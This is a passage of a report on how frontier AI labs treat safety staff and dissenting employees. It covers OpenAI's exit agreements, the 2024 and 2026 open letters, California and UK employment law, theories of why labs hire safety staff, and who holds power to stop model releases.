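A month after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox how the company kept former employees quiet. Part of their pay came as units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's future profits. The units vested over several years, which normally means that the employee then owns them for good. OpenAI's contracts worked differently:

- A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company.
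- The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date, and a promise not to reveal that the clause existed.
- If the employee refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel units that had already vested.
- Former employees could turn units into money only at sales that OpenAI organised, and the company could exclude people from these.

The last term gave OpenAI power even over people who had signed, because someone who later annoyed the company might keep their units but be unable to sell them. OpenAI also pressed people to decide quickly. Documents Piper published a few days later showed that it had given at least one departing employee a week to decide and had warned that refusing could affect the person's equity.

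Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024, and he said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million. Aschenbrenner said he also turned down equity, worth close to $1 million, because he would have had to sign.

The day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision allowing it should never have been in the company's documents, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published documents with Altman's signature that let the company cancel equity units. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but his staff had been using the clause to get signatures from departing employees.

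Five days after Altman's post, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides. OpenAI also dropped the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat to cancel equity, people who took it seriously had kept quiet, and contracts may explain some of the silence around earlier departures from its safety teams.

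In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported that they asked companies not to forbid criticism over risk-related concerns and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked for protection from retaliation, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all the signers who still worked at OpenAI. The company had by then released its former employees from non-disparagement agreements, but current employees could still face retaliation from their managers.

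### What the labs have promised since

Anthropic had used similar clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of its past exit agreements forbade criticism and did not make clear whether people could disclose this. He said that anyone who had signed one could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against a person who raised safety concerns. That October the company made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage employees, former employees or candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about Anthropic. Including candidates matters because a lab can ask applicants to sign a confidentiality agreement before an interview. A promise in a signed contract would protect employees better, because Anthropic can rewrite the policy, as it did with its pledge to pause.

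Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith got individual terms that required company approval only for writing about his work there. A less sought-after applicant might not dare to ask for similar terms.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy confirms that staff may report problems to regulators, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to give an interview. A company can welcome reports to a government agency and still punish people who tell a newspaper the same facts.

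Within the past two years, Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a memoir in March 2025 about her time at the company, then called Facebook. Meta went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting the book because her 2017 severance agreement forbade her to disparage the company. She faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Although she was not an AI researcher, Meta safety staff offered similar severance terms would know that the company might enforce them.

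Google's best-known dismissals for protest have been over conduct. In April 2024 it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said all of them had helped disrupt work, but some said they had only watched. Two years later, Turner used only internal channels for his messages and petition about the Pentagon contract, and he kept his job until he chose to leave. A Google employee who wants to object has good reason to write instead of occupying an office, although Gebru also objected in writing and her employment ended soon after.

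### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival labs published the same statement, so their employers' responses can be compared. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), begins with the labs' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories warned that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Since no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

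The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the signers' request as one for the ability to brake. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the drafters avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the full danger. This wording made the letter easier to sign, because a person could do so without believing that AI might kill everyone or that the time to act had come.

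A request to Washington for a way to slow AI had 1,134 signatures from AI insiders at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later it had more than 1,200, including some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

| Company | Some of the senior signatories | Company's response |
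|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | Welcomed the agreement on tools to slow development |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Agreed that pacing might be necessary and hoped to contribute |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | Had not replied when CNN published its report |
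| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice-president of AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | Declined to comment |

The responses come from *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report from the day of the launch. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who signed was therefore repeating something close to company policy, so the lack of any punishment would be little evidence that the lab tolerates dissent.

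Google's silence probably didn't mean disapproval. Hassabis, who still ran DeepMind, had recently called for an international body to set standards for new models. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, cited his support for being able to slow down when she explained why she had signed. Danny Sawyer, another Google researcher, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, The Decoder reports.

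Meta's employees took a greater risk. Zuckerberg had not yet published his essay against policies that delay American releases, but by September he was openly arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together. His lab's chief scientist, its director of alignment and a vice-president had all signed a statement saying that it might need to. Zhao had also written that society might not be ready for the speed of AI progress, and that it would create "unprecedented social and safety risks".

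Song lost her job at Meta about nine weeks after signing the July statement. If Meta was punishing her for the statement, it is unclear why it did not also punish Zhao or Yue.

xAI is hard to place. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* names seven companies whose employees signed, including Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, and xAI isn't one of them. A newspaper's list of companies need not be complete, and some signatories were anonymous. Even an accurate count of zero could mean that xAI's employees were afraid, that they disagreed, or that few people who cared about the subject still worked there.

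About a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, has 867 named people and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly half of those who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024 were anonymous. The difference makes sense, since the 2024 signatories accused their employers of silencing staff, while those of 2026 accused nobody. It is more surprising that so many stayed anonymous in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive had signed and OpenAI had helped with the text. Some may have feared harassment by strangers, or trouble with a future employer that takes the opposite view. Foreign employees may have worried about their visas.

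The personal comments are a better test than the signatures because some of them went much further than the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people had to coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Neither accused his employer of misconduct, as Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the panic that followed Coxon's resignation reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. An employer that tolerates a pessimistic comment on a petition may still be very nervous about a post like his.

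### What the law protects

The First Amendment restricts the American government, so it does not stop a private company from rejecting an applicant for her opinions. Federal discrimination law covers religion but not political views. In most of the United States, a lab can therefore legally refuse to hire someone because she wants AI development to stop.

California gives more protection. Section 1101 of its Labor Code forbids employers to have any "rule, regulation, or policy" that keeps employees out of politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to use the threat of dismissal to influence what employees do politically. The plaintiffs in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979) claimed that the telephone company refused to hire openly gay people. The California Supreme Court held that political activity under both sections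 includes supporting a cause as well as a party or candidate, and that campaigning for gay rights counted.

Both sections refer to "employees", but they protect applicants too. The 1979 case was about hiring, and section 98.6 of the code now bars employers from discriminating against an applicant for conduct that sections 1101 and 1102 protect. An applicant who proves an employer rejected her for this reason is entitled to the job and the wages she missed.

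Section 98.6 also has an exception that lets an employer require applicants to sign a contract against conduct that directly conflicts with its "essential enterprise-related interests", if breaking the contract would seriously disrupt its business. An AI lab could argue that publicly campaigning to ban its main product is such conduct. The applicant could answer that a bill disrupts nothing until it passes, and that the rule would have almost no effect if the exception covered ordinary lobbying. I expect a court would first ask whether the lab had required such a contract.

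SB 53's whistleblower rules, which cover only employees responsible for addressing the most serious risks, also bar labs from using contracts to prevent reports through the law's channels. A clause like OpenAI's of 2024 could therefore no longer keep such an employee from going to the state attorney general. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Aschenbrenner says his troubles began when he took a security warning to the board, so such a channel might have helped him if the law had existed in 2023.

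In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors across the country who report violations of federal law, security flaws, or a failure to respond to a serious danger. They could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it did not decide in time, sue in federal court. Employers could not make them give up these rights in a contract. Like SB 53, the bill protects people who report what they have learned at work, so it would not help an applicant rejected for her opinions.

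### An applicant who wants a pause

Suppose Clara, an interpretability researcher, has organised a petition asking California's legislature to ban the training of larger models for two years, and has spoken for it at a public hearing. A lab in San Francisco interviews her for a research job. Afterwards a recruiter writes that the team liked her work but "had concerns about the pause campaign".

SB 53 doesn't protect Clara, because she has never worked for the lab and has reported nothing about it. Sections 1101 and 98.6 might protect her, because she promoted a cause and tried to get a law passed, which is close to the core of what the California Supreme Court meant by political activity. The recruiter's email is strong evidence of why the lab turned her down. The lab might reply that one interviewer's concern is not a "policy", so Clara would want to know whether it had turned down other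 supporters of the petition. She would have a year to complain to the state's labour commissioner.

Small changes to the story would make her case much weaker. If she had only said on a podcast that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone, the lab could call this a scientific forecast rather than a political act. If she had accused the lab of faking its safety tests, it could say that it rejected her for attacking the company. If she had applied to be its lobbyist, it could reasonably object that the job was to argue against her own petition. Any of these arguments might fail, but the lab couldn't make them in the original case.

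Clara's case would change most if she didn't have the email. Most rejected applicants get only a polite sentence about how strong the other applicants were. Without the email, she could sue only on a suspicion. If the case got far enough, the lab would have to hand over its internal messages, and she would have to hope they contained what the recruiter had been careful not to tell her. She would also become known as a researcher who sues labs, in a field where a handful of companies have most of the jobs.

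Clara's position would be different again at Google DeepMind in London. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to reject applicants for a philosophical belief, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) a tribunal decided that a belief in the moral duty to fight climate change could qualify. To qualify, a belief must be more than an opinion based on the information currently available. Clara would have trouble meeting that test if she said she wanted a pause because today's alignment methods were inadequate, since better methods would change her mind. She would have a better chance if she believed that nobody has the right to endanger everyone else's life, however small the risk.

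## Why companies hire safety staff and how much those staff decide

A lab that rejects an applicant like Clara may still employ dozens of people to make its AI safe. Its reasons for employing them affect how much they can change. A lab that needs them mainly to satisfy a regulator will want test reports on time, while one whose leaders share their fears might let them delay a model.

### How many safety staff there are

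The best outside count of safety staff comes from a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The labs declined to give Olson figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of the more than 11,000 people who worked there. Anthropic had 119 of them. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again gave no figures.

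The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), who may not be employees. But it probably missed people whose online profiles don't mention safety. A lab that objects to the total could easily correct it by publishing its own count and defining who qualifies.

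For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff they had on teams that mainly do safety research. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting at least ten technical staff in its Safety Center.

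Seven months earlier, in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 people. The two figures cover different teams, so the drop doesn't mean that half of them left. The earlier figure covered three teams, including the post-training team, which probably spent much of its time making models more useful. The later figure covered one team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers.

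Differences in how companies define safety work can easily outweigh real differences in their staffing. A lab with 1,000 employees might have 25 who study alignment, 40 who build filters against misuse, 60 who protect its computers from hackers and 15 who write policy. It could truthfully say that 2.5% of its employees work on safety, counting only the alignment researchers, or 14%, counting all four groups.

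Spending is even harder to compare because the labs don't publish safety budgets. Outsiders can't check, for example, whether a lab spends a third of its AI research budget on safety and ethics, as Song and her co-authors demanded in *Science*. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to its nonprofit foundation, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", and promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. But the promise doesn't include a split between the two causes, and money for outside projects reveals little about what the company spends on its own safety staff.

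In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) looked at jobs open in early March. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. The published breakdown has no separate figure for safety. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or none, and a lab with a full safety team doesn't need to advertise.

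Companies are becoming less willing to answer such questions. They engaged less with Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* in 2025 than in 2024, and its researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. As a result, outsiders could not have verified whether OpenAI followed the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 call to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

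### The law requires reports

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their safety work when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

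If these laws were the main reason for hiring safety staff, labs would hire most of them shortly before a deadline and give them mainly testing and paperwork, whatever the labs' leaders believed. The labs' published documents fit this prediction, as the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

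Regulation does not explain the hiring very well. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team two years before California passed SB 53, and xAI's safety team had lost its leaders by February 2026, a month after the law took effect. The European code comes closest to requiring safety staff, because signatories promise adequate resources for the people who manage the most serious risks. xAI signed that part of the code in 2025 and then lost most of its safety team. Meta refused to sign the code but recruited Virtue AI's founders a year later.

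The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A lab that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53, which is less than two years of the base pay OpenAI offered its head of preparedness, and probably less than the bad publicity would cost.

The law may be a bigger factor at Z.ai. The institute's reviewers thought the company's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation, since Z.ai has published no framework of its own. Z.ai did report a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI reported no such policy.

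### Safety work makes products usable

A company that sells an AI agent needs it to obey instructions, keep secrets and resist hackers. If labs hire safety staff for this reason, they would pay for safety work that customers notice and neglect dangers that wouldn't hurt sales until it was too late.

Much of the evidence fits a commercial explanation for safety work. Meta's delay of Muse and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra served commercial interests as well as safety, and Z.ai's Safety Center does product safety almost by definition.

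But customers don't always want more safeguards. People who used Grok to make sexualised pictures wanted fewer, so xAI had a commercial reason to neglect work that Meta had a commercial reason to fund. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that customer demand or the fear of costly regulation may give labs a profit motive for safety, but warns that competition can distort the calculation. If a rival is about to launch, a month of extra testing costs a lab more in lost sales than it would in a quiet year, although the testing is just as useful.

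This explanation also does not easily account for research with no obvious buyer. Anthropic pays people to study how researchers could lose control of future systems, and OpenAI did the same with its Superalignment team. A company that cared only about next year's sales would leave such work to universities, though the work may eventually make money.

### Skilled people are scarce

Few people can do frontier AI research, and labs compete hard for them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was said to be keeping some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they left. A lab that is short of talent can be expected to put up with opinions it dislikes, especially from people it can't easily replace.

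The best-known recruits fit this well, since Leike, Tsimerman and Carlsmith were all unusually sought after.

A visible safety team can also help a lab recruit other engineers. Fortune noted that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers, and Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of Altman might be helping rivals hire researchers. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks labs' fear of losing such people gives staff real power. He says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs are scared employees will decide they work for "the bad guys".

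However, scarcity explains hiring better than it explains what happens afterwards. Meta let three professors go after just over three months. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and Wiblin says it gave each of them a different, weak reason. OpenAI later said there had been a larger breach of trust but didn't specify it. If the company was short of alignment researchers, it must have thought that keeping these three would be worse than losing them.

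### Appointments reassure outsiders

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why organisations have so many departments and procedures that seem to do little. They argued that organisations often adopt these because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following the formal rules strictly might interfere with daily work, so managers keep the formal structure separate from that work, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers also avoid inspecting the results too closely. A hospital, for instance, may count the patients it treats instead of those it cures.

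A decoupled safety team would have a prominent leader and an impressive name, but engineers would train and release models much as they would have without it. The company would create or advertise safety jobs when it was being criticized, and would rather talk about the team's existence than let anyone measure its effect.

Some of this has happened. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI advertised several jobs explaining its safety work to the public. One advertisement called for "evidence-backed safety impact retrospectives". Another called for explaining the remaining uncertainties as well as the precautions, so the work need not be propaganda. People in these jobs aren't safety staff by this report's definition, but a company could count them to report a larger safety staff. The labs' refusal to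 publish headcounts also fits the theory.

The delays and pauses of 2026 fit less well with the view that safety work is purely ceremonial. OpenAI lost two weeks of training in August, 11 days in September and a planned release in October, which should not have happened if its safety effort were only for show. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI was under so much pressure by then that it had to sacrifice something to look respectable. That is possible, but a company that makes real sacrifices to look respectable is still changing what it does in practice.

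Work on real safety problems can also mislead outsiders. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, including Hendrycks, gave many language models general tests in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and combined the results into one capability score for each model. Scores on many popular safety tests correlated closely with this capability score. A lab could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a safety test and announce progress on safety, even if its safety team had contributed nothing.

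The success figures a safety team reports need to be compared with results from an equally capable model without the team's safeguards. If the new model refuses more dangerous requests than that one, the team deserves credit. An improvement over last year's weaker model might have come from capability alone.

### Leaders share the worry

If leaders' fears were the main reason companies hire safety staff, the labs with the most frightened leaders would have the most secure safety teams, and those teams could delay a model even when the delay cost money.

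Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and by Glass.ai's count the company employed nearly a third of the safety staff at the four labs. But in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, while its leaders were still warning about extinction.

Leaders' opinions clearly don't determine whether a company has safety staff. Musk warned about extinction for years before he founded xAI, yet its safety team almost disappeared, while Zuckerberg complains about "doom" but hired a director of alignment. Leaders' opinions may still affect which problems the staff work on and how long they stay.

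Leaders can also share a fear but disagree about who should act on it. Musk said safety was everyone's job. Altman and Amodei want all labs to slow down together, which lets each keep building until the others agree. A researcher who wants her own lab to stop first may find that her chief executive rejects that proposal, which would change her work, while agreeing with nearly everything else she says.

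### Researchers want the work

Labs also employ people who worry about AI because those people apply for safety jobs. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explain why this benefits an employer. They had schools, public services and charities in mind, but their model also applies to a safety team.

In the model, a project either succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the employer gains π, and the worker gets a bonus b plus personal satisfaction worth θ to her. She can raise the chance of success, e, by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. If everything is measured in millions of dollars and her effort costs her e²/2, she chooses e to maximize e(b + θ) − e²/2, which gives e = b + θ. The employer knows this and chooses the bonus that maximizes its expected gain, (b + θ)(π − b). That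 bonus is (π − θ)/2.

So the more a worker cares about the result, the smaller the bonus her employer needs to offer, and she still works harder. Suppose that solving a certain safety problem is worth $800,000 to a lab, which can hire one of three equally skilled researchers at the same basic salary:

| Researcher | What success is worth to her | Bonus for success | Chance of success | Lab's expected gain after the bonus |
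|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about safety | $0 | $400,000 | 40% | $160,000 |
| Cares, but distrusts the lab | $200,000 | $300,000 | 50% | $250,000 |
| Cares, and trusts the lab | $400,000 | $200,000 | 60% | $360,000 |

The second researcher gets less satisfaction than the third because she fears that the lab will use her solution to release something more dangerous. The lab would rather have the third, but it still has a purely commercial reason to hire a critic like the second, because it gains more from her than from someone who doesn't care. She may accept the job because no university can offer her the same models to study.

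But if she criticises the lab in public, and that costs it $100,000 on average, the lab's expected gain from hiring her falls to $150,000 and the indifferent researcher becomes the better choice. A lab that thinks this way would welcome private pessimists and avoid outspoken ones unless they were very good at their jobs.

It is hard to tell whether safety researchers accept less pay. Hendrycks took $1 a year from xAI, but he had another job, and the $555,000 that OpenAI offered is not low pay. California requires most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, so somebody could compare the advertised pay for alignment jobs with that for other research jobs at the same lab and level. Lower pay for alignment jobs would support the model.

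The movement of staff between labs is better evidence. Besley and Ghatak expect motivated workers to move to employers whose aims they share. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and Leike and Coxon both gave safety as a reason for making that move. Their model also implies that an employer that changes its aims will lose some of the goodwill that had substituted for pay. Turner objected to Google's military contract partly because the company had abandoned a principle he had counted on.

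### What blocked responsible-AI teams

Researchers have interviewed people who do similar work at technology companies, though mostly on present harms such as bias. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues analysed interviews with about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers described three main obstacles:

- Launches. Product teams cared most about releasing software on time, so ethics staff had trouble getting attention for anything that might cause a delay.
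- Measurement. Companies rewarded progress they could count, and the ethics staff could seldom put a number on harm they had prevented.
- Reorganisation. Frequent changes of team destroyed the personal contacts that ethics staff relied on to find out what engineers were building.

The staff Ali and colleagues studied had little formal authority, so they had to persuade coworkers one at a time. This made raising a problem personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Ali and colleagues concluded that the companies' practices were decoupled from their policies, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

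Two other studies support this. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found that many companies acted on ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press. David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who develop software and interviewed 21. The participants' concerns ranged from a single flaw to whether a product should exist, and what they could do depended heavily on their power in the company. Some felt unable to object because they needed the income or a visa.

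These studies rely on volunteers, who may be unhappier than their colleagues, and the interviews took place before most labs had safety frameworks. But the complaints are very similar to recent ones. OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams, and Google's responsibility staff feared they would lose access because of their move to another division.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until October 2026, also described a company that fixes problems only once they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. This is one person's account, but he isn't an obvious alarmist. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't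 very worried about extinction.

### Who can stop a release

A team with formal power depends less on persuasion. The published safety frameworks give safety staff very little of it:

- OpenAI. The chief executive can overrule the safety advisory group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove. OpenAI also told the institute that outside safety tests had finished only after many of its own teams were already using the model, which is too late to prevent an accident inside the company.
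- Anthropic. Before the rewrite of February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision together. Of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic described such a risk officer in detail. But Jared Kaplan, who has held the post, is also a co-founder, so he is not independent of the leadership.
- Google DeepMind. Internal councils review models that reach a danger threshold. The institute could not tell whether any of them can halt a release against the wishes of executives.
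- Meta. Under its 2025 framework, a leadership team approves a release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Zuckerberg has since promised the board a role.
- xAI. The institute found no procedure that connects a dangerous test result with the decision to release a model.
- Z.ai. It has published no framework, so its rules are unknown.

None of these documents clearly gives safety staff a veto. The staff still have some influence, because a chief executive who ignores a written warning risks serious consequences if the model later causes harm. But that influence depends on how much the chief executive fears those consequences.

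The wording of the frameworks gives leaders even more discretion. In many of them, the company writes that it "may consider" an important step such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and in several it judges a model's risk by comparison with competitors' models. If three labs each promise that their models will be no more dangerous than the others', and one lowers its standards, the other two can follow without breaking their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of what competitors might do.

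A government could provide the veto that safety staff lack, but labs try to influence that veto too. In autumn 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately became public. Wiblin says that under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to stop a model's training, and would have to prove an imminent danger to a single court in Washington. Each order would expire after 45 days. He thinks these limits would make reckless work very hard to stop, though he understands why Anthropic, which has quarrelled with the Trump administration, doesn't want to give the administration wide powers. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that restricts the states.

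### The cases compared

Christiano has the best claim in these cases to formal power over releases, through his seat on OpenAI's board. "None known" means no public source describes a right to delay, change or stop a model.

| Person and company | Leaders' position | Person's view | Post | Decision rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, xAI | Musk had long called AI an existential threat | Extinction is a serious risk; another AI company would worsen competition | Part-time adviser, 2023 | None known | Still listed as adviser in April 2025; unclear since |
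| Devin Kim, xAI | Same; he alleges that Ba called safety "useless" | Worried about advanced AI, but said so privately | Engineer, later on the safety team | None known | Fired in September 2025; sued in June 2026 |
| Dawn Song, Meta | Zuckerberg rejects "doom" and an industry-wide slowdown | Extinction is a serious risk; governments should be ready to halt development | Vice-president of AI research, 2026 | None known | Meta let her and her team go in October 2026 |
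| Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI | Altman spoke of "severe risks" | Warned of "irrecoverable harm" when he took the job | Head of preparedness, 2026 | Advice; the chief executive decides | Moved to work on self-improving AI after about five months |
| Jacob Tsimerman, OpenAI | Altman had endorsed the 2023 extinction statement | Co-wrote a paper on how AI could kill everyone | Safety researcher, announced in 2026 | None known | Founded an institute instead; unclear whether he ever started |
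| Paul Christiano, OpenAI | Altman called for slower development | The industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to control AI | Board member, 2026 | A vote on the board; accounts differ on its power over releases | Joined in September 2026 |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | Amodei fears extinction | OpenAI put products before safety | Senior alignment researcher, 2024 | None known | Still there in January 2026 |
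| Joe Carlsmith, Anthropic | Amodei fears extinction but builds frontier models | No company should build superintelligence yet, including Anthropic | Helps to write Claude's constitution, 2025 | Influence on the text; none known over releases | Joined with agreed freedom to publish |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Supported ethics research, but not a paper criticising large language models | Other companies' face software was biased; later, that language models may be too big | Co-leader of the Ethical AI team | None known; managers could block her papers | Lost her job in December 2020 |
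| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025 | Wanted firm limits on military use; published this after leaving | Safety researcher | None known | Left in June 2026 |
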